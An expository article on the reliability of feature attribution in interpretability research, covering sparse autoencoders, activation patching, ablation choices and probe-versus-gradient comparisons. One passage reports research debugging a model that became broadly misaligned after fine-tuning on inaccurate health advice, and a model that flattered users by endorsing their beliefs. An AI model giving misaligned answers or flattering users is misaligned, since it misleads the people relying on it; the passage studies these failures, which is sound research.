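# Noise in feature attribution and the limits of simple importance measures

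## What an importance score claims

Feature attribution assigns each part of a neural network, or each part of its input, an importance score, which is a number for how much that part matters to something the network does. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually rank the parts by score, keep the top ones and treat them as the features responsible for the behavior. Developers then use the list to decide what to amplify, switch off, edit or monitor.

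In the broad sense, a feature is any unit that receives a score. Many papers use the word only for one kind of unit, the latents described below, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

### The units that get scored

The simplest unit is an input variable, such as a pixel, a column in a table, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. Other units are inside the network. A neuron is a single number in one of the network's layers, and the value a unit takes on a given input is its activation. Transformer language models also have attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each position separately. The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the search. The language models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP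 blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a high score on a neuron hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Its direction stays fixed, and its activation strength changes with the input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the two halves of an SAE as

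$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, takes an activation vector $x$ and produces one number per latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero. In the TopK variant, which *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) analyses, only the $k$ latents with the largest positive encoder scores keep a nonzero strength. The decoder multiplies each nonzero strength by its latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the team behind the Qwen language models, pairs an activation vector of 4,096 numbers with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. Only 50 or 100 of those latents are active at a time.

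The approximation always leaves something out. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that the leftover accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and they scored it as a separate unit. Crowdworkers in the same study rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But unlike neurons, which are part of the model's architecture, latents depend on which dictionary the researcher trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a graph of latents as a hypothesis about the model's computation, which seems right. A concept missing from the dictionary cannot appear on a list of important latents, however good the scoring is.

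### From a sentence to a score

A feature's importance is relative to an output metric, which in practice has to be a single number. The standard example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A language model assigns each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Much of this research still uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Its logit difference averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. At that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

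A component that raises both names equally leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the metric ignores components that only predict that some name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the metric in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, but warn that it can't distinguish a gain for the right name from a loss for the wrong one, since either raises the difference.

A direct way to score a feature is to ablate it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average, and measuring the change in the output metric. Zero can be a poor choice because later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names instead. These averages keep the grammatical information but remove what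 the model needs to pick the right name.

Activation patching replaces the feature's activation with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt, and again measures the change in the metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build the contrasting IOI prompt by changing one word. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and now the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model three times:

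1. on the clean prompt, storing the activations;
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the metric;
3. on the corrupted prompt again, with one head's activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

The score is the share of the lost logit difference that the overwriting restores:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For example, if the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after patching, the head scores 1.5/6, or 0.25. Researchers also do the reverse, putting corrupted activations into the clean run. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring clean values tests whether a feature is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting corrupted values tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

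Ablation removes everything an activation carried on that prompt (or everything that departs from the average), while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. A head that tracks whether the sentence is in English behaves the same on both, so it scores about zero, even if the model would fail without it. Replacing all the names with new ones lets the same procedure detect more of the relevant components. A patching score therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the feature.

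### From scores to a list

Methods in this area differ a lot in their mathematics, but most of them fit one procedure:

1. Score each feature on each prompt.
2. Average the scores over prompts.
3. Apply a cutoff.
4. Call the survivors the task's features.

A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that a researcher selects and says carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues assembled the IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads, with a good deal of manual inspection.

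*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats this procedure as an estimation problem. The score of component $e$ on a prompt $x$ with its contrasting prompt $x'$ is $S(e, x, x')$. The researcher wants the mean of $S$ over every prompt pair that counts as an instance of the task, $\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e, x, x')]$. In practice, the researcher averages $S$ over a finite sample of pairs and uses a selection rule to turn the averages into a circuit, and each step can introduce a different kind of error.

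The risk at the scoring step is measuring a proxy for a latent's effect on the output, such as how strongly it fires or a gradient calculation used in place of a real intervention. Researchers often have little choice. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a search over nearly 600,000 latents, and intervening on each would take a separate run of the model. Researchers therefore usually resort to attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once as the gradient times the change in activation.

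An average score depends on which prompts were sampled, because scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out. A head that adds 1 to the metric on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half gets the same average as a head that does nothing.

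There is no agreed rule for setting the cutoff. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. Li and Subramani select the top K% of units on each prompt, with K from 1 to 30, and then keep the units selected on a large enough share of the prompts. In a case study of subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues set their threshold fairly high to keep the number of features they had to label by hand manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 features and error terms, and it recovered about a fifth of the model's performance when everything else was set to its average. That is a reasonable way to get a readable diagram, but the size of such a circuit partly reflects how many features the annotators were willing to label.

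*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) illustrates how much the cutoff can matter. In an ordinarily trained model, 1,612 latents were active at the relevant positions of IOI prompts. The top 48 covered half of the total attribution (the sum of the absolute scores), the top 193 covered 80%, and the top 343 covered 90%. A paper could report any of these three counts as the size of the IOI circuit, though they all come from the same scores.

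Researchers mostly compare two selected sets using the Jaccard overlap, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two lists of 100 features that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one third. Méloux and colleagues used it to compare circuits from resampled prompts and found that the circuits were unstable.

The last step, naming, is easy to overlook, perhaps because it involves no computation. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results support claims only about the prompts in the experiment. Calling the features "the features for IOI" extends the result to every sentence with two names and a gift in it, and also implies that IOI is their function.

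### Three claims behind one number

Calling a feature "important for IOI" could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the feature is active while the model does the task (activity). A stronger claim is that the model's output would change if the feature's activation changed (dependence). The strongest is that the feature contributes to this task in particular, rather than to tasks in general (specificity).

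A feature's activation can track a model's output even when the output does not depend on that feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how closely their activations tracked the model's output across prompts. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, so it shows that a latent's rank can differ from its effect, but not how often this happens.

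Dependence also does not establish specificity, because a component that is critical for one task can be critical for all of them. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks across six tasks. With one common scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Most of the tasks did depend on the components in their circuits, but those components were mostly the same from task to task.

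How much this matters depends on what the list is for. Activity is enough for monitoring. *Qwen-Scope* includes a classifier for toxic text built on selected latents, and such a classifier works if the latents fire on toxic text, whether or not they affect the model's next word. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards some concept, so it needs the output to depend on that feature. Yet the usual method, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes it, picks latents by comparing their activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, which is evidence only of activity. Latents picked by activity can still work for steering. When a Qwen model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, its developers ranked latents by activation strength on the bad response, found a Chinese-language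 latent near the top, and stopped the mixing by suppressing it.

Permanently ablating or editing a model also requires specificity, or the change damages other abilities. Marks and colleagues did this successfully with a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had mostly learned gender. They ablated the latents that a person, reading them one by one, had judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Li and Subramani worry about methods that edit whole weight matrices based on localization alone, since the same matrices may support many other tasks.

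### Random error and bias

Two kinds of error can put the wrong features on a list, and they need different remedies. Random error comes from the particular prompts sampled, and more data reduces it. If scores vary across prompts by half their mean, as in the exact measurements of Méloux and colleagues, the average over 100 independent prompts is typically off by about 5% of the mean, and using 400 prompts halves that error. More data does not reduce bias. If a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removing a latent is off in the same direction on prompt after prompt, averaging over a million prompts will not remove the error.

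Papers often use "noise" for both chance variation and systematic differences unrelated to the trait being studied. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ranks latents by comparing responses that show a persona with responses that do not. For a "Quantitative" persona, the top-ranked latents included some for citing research and statistics, as expected, but also one for mixed safety refusals, which has no obvious connection to the persona. The paper attributes some of this noise to variation in the responses that is unrelated to the persona, such as an unintended shift in style caused by the contrasting prompts. If the responses differ only by chance, generating more of them will push the unrelated latents down the ranking. But if the persona prompts also change the style reliably, more responses will only make the style latents' high ranks more stable,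 even though those latents do not represent the persona.

A further problem, which fits neither description, is that several different circuits may explain the evidence equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since some of the variation could come from small samples or rough approximations.

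## Ranking features by when they activate

The importance scores that are easiest to compute use only recorded activations. The researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, records how strongly each latent fires and what the model does, and ranks the latents by how closely their activation correlates with the model's behavior. Because the researcher doesn't intervene on the model, the scores are evidence of when latents are active, not of whether they affect the behavior.

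### Four scores from the same recordings

Let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of latent $j$ on prompt $i$, usually averaged over several tokens. Let $y_i$ be the outcome, either a class (1 if the model failed, 0 if it succeeded) or a continuous number, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | $D_j = \bar z_j^{(1)} - \bar z_j^{(0)}$ |
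| Correlation with the outcome | $r_j = \operatorname{cov}(z_j, y)\,/\,(\sigma_{z_j}\sigma_y)$ |
| Significance test (Welch's $t$) | $t_j = D_j \,/\, \sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}$ |
| Coefficient of a linear probe | $\beta_j = \operatorname{cov}(z_j, y)\,/\,\sigma_{z_j}^2$ |

Here $\bar z_j^{(1)}$ and $\bar z_j^{(0)}$ are the latent's average activations in the two classes, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are its standard deviations within them, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of prompts. A linear probe is a linear model fitted to predict the outcome from activations, and its coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome per unit of activation. Researchers also report Cohen's $d$, which is $D_j$ divided by the standard deviation pooled over the two classes. Unlike $t$, $d$ doesn't grow just because there are more prompts.

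If a share $p$ of the prompts has $y = 1$, the covariance is $p(1-p)D_j$, so these scores all start from the same comparison and differ in what they divide it by. The division can change the ranking a lot. Ranking by the coefficient $\beta_j = r_j\,\sigma_y/\sigma_{z_j}$ favors latents that hardly vary. If two latents have the same correlation but one has a tenth of the other's standard deviation, its coefficient is ten times as large.

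### A latent that fires when the model fails

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used such scores to look for latents linked to failure in GPT-2 small. The model got 61 of 300 IOI prompts wrong. Of the 24,576 latents in an SAE at layer 8, 146 differed significantly in activation between failures and successes after correction for multiple testing. Latent 17,491 had the largest difference, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes (Cohen's $d$ = 2.93).

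An automatic labeler had described this latent as representing encryption and security keys. It mattered in these sentences about two people and a gift because some of them mention keys. Each prompt includes one of eight objects, and the latent barely activated unless the object was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts with keys, but only 19 of the other 255.

A test did not support the explanation this suggests, which is that the model confuses door keys with cryptographic keys and the confusion disrupts its handling of the names. If that were right, removing the latent should help. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the latent's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one fewer correct answer. Accuracy on the other prompts didn't change.

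The ablation rules out only the simplest version of the explanation. The damage might happen in an earlier layer, or several latents that fire together might share the effect, so that removing one makes little difference. Still, it would have been a mistake to report latent 17,491 as the cause of the failures. The choice of that latent was also somewhat arbitrary. In repeats of the audit on four more random sets of prompts, the model again failed at least 75% of the keys prompts, but another latent ranked first each time.

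### What recorded activations leave open

A better statistic would not solve this problem in general. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts do not by themselves determine what an intervention will do.

To see why, take a model whose activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose $x_2$ is 0 on every recorded prompt. The recorded outputs fit the rules $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 100x_2$ equally well, so every correlation, test statistic and probe coefficient is the same under both. But adding 1 to $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged under the first rule and raises it by 100 under the second.

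This problem can also affect a latent that fires on some prompts and not on others. Activations vary along its direction, but many other things vary at the same time. Unless the differences between prompts can be combined to give exactly that direction, we can't tell from the recordings what would happen if the activations changed along it alone.

The formal version needs a definition of the effect. Let $H$ be the model's activations at the chosen layer, $F(H)$ the output metric and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in $H$ changes slightly. The first-order effect, which treats the output as a straight line around the current activations, is

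$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Attribution patching computes the same quantity. Guo and colleagues call it the intervention attribution.

Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build from differences between naturally occurring activations. Pick any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any natural activation $x_1$, and define a second output function

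$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1).$$

On natural activations, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. But the added term shifts the gradient by $\zeta$, so the first-order effect becomes $\alpha(\Delta) + \bar u^\top \zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average change from the intervention. If any part of $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this effect any real number, so the recorded data don't determine its size or sign.

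The result assumes that the class of possible output functions is broad enough to contain every $F_\zeta$. Someone who knew more about what the network could compute might narrow the range. The result also doesn't establish how often activation rankings are wrong in practice. Guo and colleagues found that about 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the span of their observed activations, but they measured this within groups of at most eleven prompts. Eleven prompts give at most ten independent directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each token, so the figure was bound to be high. The figure doesn't show how much a large and varied corpus would leave undetermined.

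Interpretability researchers have access to the network, so they can get the missing information by running one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to get gradients) per prompt.

### Why a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation says nothing about how far the output would move under an intervention, but a probe coefficient can be turned into a prediction. Multiply the coefficient by the average amount by which the intervention changes the probe's input, and call the result $\rho(\Delta)$. Guo and colleagues show that its gap from the first-order effect splits exactly into three terms:

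$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \underbrace{v^\top(b - \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the average gradient, $b$ is the slope of a linear fit of the output on all the activations, and $v$ is the way the activations usually move together when the probe's input changes by the given amount.

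The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. For example, suppose the activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube. A line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points, so the probe predicts a third of the first-order effect.

Omitted variables, a familiar problem in statistics, are probably the most intuitive reason an activation score can mislead. If two activations always rise and fall together and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first will still have a coefficient of 1, even though steering the first alone does not change the output. SAEs make this problem likely because several latents often share one concept.

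The covariance term matters for ablation because ablation changes the activations more on prompts where the latent fires strongly. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity gives the wrong first-order effect. Suppose the activation is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is a quarter of its square. The probe predicts that zeroing the activation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, while the first-order effect is a drop of 1. The actual average drop is 0.5, so the probe is correct here and the gradient estimate is twice too large. Because the decomposition measures distance from the first-order effect, and gradient estimates can also be wrong, experiments are needed to check how well either method predicts a real intervention.

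### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues ran that check on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations, giving a word's antonym or last letter, indirect object identification (IOI), and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. They measured output by the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations for the task.

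They fitted each probe only to prompts with the same task, answer and length. This was a sensible precaution, because in a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts at once, typically 63–82% of the coefficient came from differences between answers and lengths.

One test steered slightly along each of the ten latents per task with the largest probe coefficients. Compared with the measured effects, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and 21–50% of them, depending on the model, had the wrong sign. The gradient was closer to the measured effect for all 380 combinations of latent and task. This is unsurprising, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is by definition accurate for small enough steps. With steps as large as a latent's highest activation, the gradient still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases, compared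 with 50–83% for the coefficients. At five times that size, the gradient estimate failed for most of the latents picked by the paper's main activation-based method.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole activation at once. The middle columns of this table show how often each prediction had the same sign as the measured effect of zeroing one latent, counting only ablations that had an effect. The last two columns show the effect of zeroing a set of up to ten latents, measured on prompts that were not used to choose the set.

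| Model | Gradient: right sign | Probe: right sign | Set chosen by gradient | Set chosen by probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.467 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.511 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.165 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.310 | 0.001 |

The probe figures need careful interpretation because random guessing would get the sign right half the time. The probe takes its input only from the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there, and the comparison counts a prediction of zero as a miss. Excluding cases where either prediction is negligible, the probe and the gradient agreed in sign for 217 of 331 latent-task combinations, or about two thirds.

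When the probe uses activations averaged over the whole prompt, almost none of its predictions are zero by construction. But on the two Gemma models, its sign disagreed with the gradient's in 46–54% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. The choice of token therefore explains the very low numbers in the table, but only part of the probe's weakness.

The comparison of selected sets is the closest to how people use these scores. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the plain difference in class means in 24 of the 28, though on Gemma-2-2B the two methods did about equally well on average. The paper's main activation-based method, FDFI, which corrects for dependence between latents, had smaller effects than the gradient in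 23, but the difference was too uncertain to separate the two methods. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their overall results. It also scores sets by the size of their effect on the answer, which is what the gradient method selects for, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more useful intervention.

The "Turkish" example comes from the same experiments and uses FDFI's ranking. Zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd, but only the 23rd had much effect on the answer. The top latent fired strongly, but changes in its direction barely affected the output. The gradient predicted both results closely. The pattern was weaker on two similar prompts, where zeroing the 23rd latent raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the fact, using a rule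 that allowed only tasks where the gradient's set had beaten FDFI's, and only one model and task qualified.

### Selecting latents by their contribution to the output

A developer who wants to know why a model misbehaves faces the same choice of score. Researchers at OpenAI had been comparing a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning. They listed the latents whose activations changed most, then steered with each one to see whether it affected the behavior. Steering with every latent in a dictionary of about two million would take too much compute, so latents whose activations change too little to make the list are never tested.

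Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step. They sampled pairs of responses from a single model, one bad and one acceptable, to the same prompt. For latent $j$ at token $t$ they computed

$$\delta_{j,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_j)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_j\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over a broad range of prompts, $d_j$ the latent's direction, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on the response. The loss falls as the response becomes more likely. A large positive $\delta_{j,t}$ therefore means that resetting this direction to its average should make the response less likely. They averaged over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the acceptable response from the value for the bad one, and averaged again over pairs.

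They first used 35 pairs of responses to study a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in much broader ways. They then used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case, they took the top 100 latents by attribution difference and the top 100 by activation difference. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent and a separate, well-behaved model towards it. In the first case, GPT-5 graded the new responses for misalignment.

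In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behavior in either direction, and the average change was larger. The same latent ranked first by attribution both times. It activates on heated political argument, and steering a well-behaved model with it increased misaligned responses by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The steering check is a strength because it tests the lists with an intervention that neither score computes. But the comparison changed both the score and what was being compared, since the activation difference was between two models and the attribution difference was between two responses from one model. Some of the improvement may come from the closer match between paired responses rather than from the gradient. Ranking features by activation difference on the same pairs would have separated these two effects.

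*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the gradient's contribution. Its method, GradSAE, ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the gradient of the output, while its baseline ranks them by activation alone. Both were tested on Gemma 2 9B Instruct with questions about short passages, using only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Zeroing the ten latents with the highest average activation lowered the share of exact answers to 91.8%, while zeroing GradSAE's top ten lowered it to 51.2%.

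This difference is large, but the baseline is weak. It ranks latents by average activation alone, so a latent that fires on almost any English text can rank high. Ranking by the difference in activation between two classes would have removed many such latents. GradSAE's advantage was also much smaller for producing a particular output. Shu and colleagues replaced the model's top latents with those from a different question about the same passage and counted how often the model answered that question instead. With ten latents replaced, it did so 8.0% of the time using GradSAE and 4.6% using the baseline, so knowing which latents an answer depends on is evidently not enough to make the model give a different one.

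### Latents that miss their own concept

Besides being hard to infer a latent's effect from, activity can miss some instances of the concept the latent is supposed to represent. A latent labeled "harmful requests" may fire on only some harmful requests, and reading the texts it fires on would not reveal the ones it missed.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activate a latent, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. They call this share the latent's sensitivity. In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents they tested scored well. But of 1,347 latents that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

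To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers showed human judges texts that had failed to activate a latent alongside texts that had activated it, without saying which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, against 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. One known cause is that a specific latent can fire in place of a general one, as when an "algebra" latent fires and a "math" latent does not. Tian and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding latents that fired too rarely or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the sample in the largest SAEs.

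Low sensitivity lowers an activation score. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 90% of the prompts in one class and never on the other class, with equal numbers of prompts in each. Its Cohen's $d$ is about 4.2. If it fires on only half of the first class, $d$ falls to about 1.4, even if it has the same effect on the output when it does fire. A researcher ranking by $d$ would put it well down the list, and would probably select several narrower latents that each cover part of the concept.

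### When activity is all that matters

Activation scores are still useful because they need no gradients and no repeated runs of the model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded activations for their 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a laptop, and the statistics took less than 30 seconds. Activation scores are only modestly faster to compute than gradients, since one backward pass per prompt covers every latent. Their more important advantage may be that they work with any label someone can attach to a text, including a human judgment unrelated to the model's next word, whereas a gradient requires a metric computed from the model's output.

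A latent can be useful for detecting errors even if it doesn't cause them. Latent 17,491 failed as an explanation of GPT-2's errors, but on its own it predicted them fairly well. Its AUC was 0.839, which means it ranks a randomly chosen failed prompt above a randomly chosen successful one about 84% of the time. The top 100 latents together reached 0.927. A simple classifier on the raw activations, without any SAE, reached 0.929, so the latents made the warning signs easier to interpret but didn't improve prediction. Most of that accuracy came from detecting the word "keys". On prompts without it, only five latents still differed significantly between failures and successes, and a monitor built on the original ranking would probably do much worse.

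Activation scores can also help someone explore a model without a particular hypothesis. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of exploration, and tries it on a model that sorts news articles by topic. Among the articles on which each latent fires, the tool computes the share on which the classifier made a chosen error, such as labeling a science story as business. Sorting latents by that share gives the user a short list to read. The five PhD students in a pilot generally found the rankings helpful, but some complained that latents were hard to interpret or did not fire again on similar text they typed in themselves.

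## Removing features one at a time

Ablation avoids the main weakness of activation scores, because the researcher changes the model and measures what happens to the output. For a feature $i$ and a replacement value $r$, the score on one prompt is

$$\Delta_i = F(\text{intact model}) - F(\text{model with feature } i \text{ set to } r),$$

where $F$ is the output metric. Everything upstream of the feature stays the same, and everything downstream recomputes from the new value. The score is an exact answer to a narrow question, which is how much the output changes if this one feature takes the value $r$ and the researcher touches nothing else. People tend to read it as the answer to a broader question, which is how much of the task the feature carries out. The two answers can be very different.

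### Choosing the replacement value

A network has no setting for "feature absent", so an ablation always replaces the feature's value with another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices of replacement with the method it proposes, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | What replaces the feature's activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | its average over the task's prompts |
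| Resample | its activation on another prompt, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | its activation on a matched prompt that lacks the key information |
| Optimal | a constant trained to do as little damage as possible |

Replacing a feature's value can lower performance in two ways. It deletes the information the feature carried about the prompt, and it can insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Suppose a head copies the name "Mary" to the output. If the replacement comes from a sentence about Anna, the later layers lose the evidence for Mary and receive evidence for Anna. A value that never occurs in normal use can be even worse, because the later layers were not trained to handle it. The importance score includes both effects, although only the effect of the deletion reflects how much the feature matters.

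Zero looks like a neutral choice, but for many features it is an extreme one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how extreme by pairing each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If the activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the feature the value that goes with the opposite answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 2, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −2. That pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement itself would. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. If the dataset's mean is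 2 and a pair has activations of 3.2 and 3.0, the dose for the first prompt is −11.

In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the choice changed the answer. The experimenter had found a latent that fires when a word or phrase repeats, and wanted to know which attention head in the same layer drives it. This table shows how much ablating each head changed the latent's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
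|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation points clearly to head 3, whose removal lowers the latent's activation by 57%. Under mean ablation, the largest effect is a small rise in activation when head 2 is removed. These figures come from a single run at one layer, so their exact sizes don't mean much, but the difference between the two methods is hard to ignore. One possible explanation is that the latent relies on head 3's average output, which mean ablation preserves, and hardly at all on how that output varies from prompt to prompt.

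Optimal ablation tries to strip out the spoofing. It replaces the feature with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{model with the feature set to } a,\ \text{intact model})\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A constant can't by definition, and a random replacement is a mixture of constants, whose average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. So if zero ablation costs more than optimal ablation, the extra cost must come from the value it inserted, since both delete everything the feature carried about the prompt.

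The extra cost turns out to be large. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

By this argument, about nine tenths of what zero ablation measures for a typical component comes from inserting a zero. The second row matters more for anyone drawing up a list of features, because it concerns the order of the scores rather than their size. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as probably the best of the older measures where good matched prompts exist, although it isn't a ground truth either. Of the methods compared, zero ablation agrees with it least.

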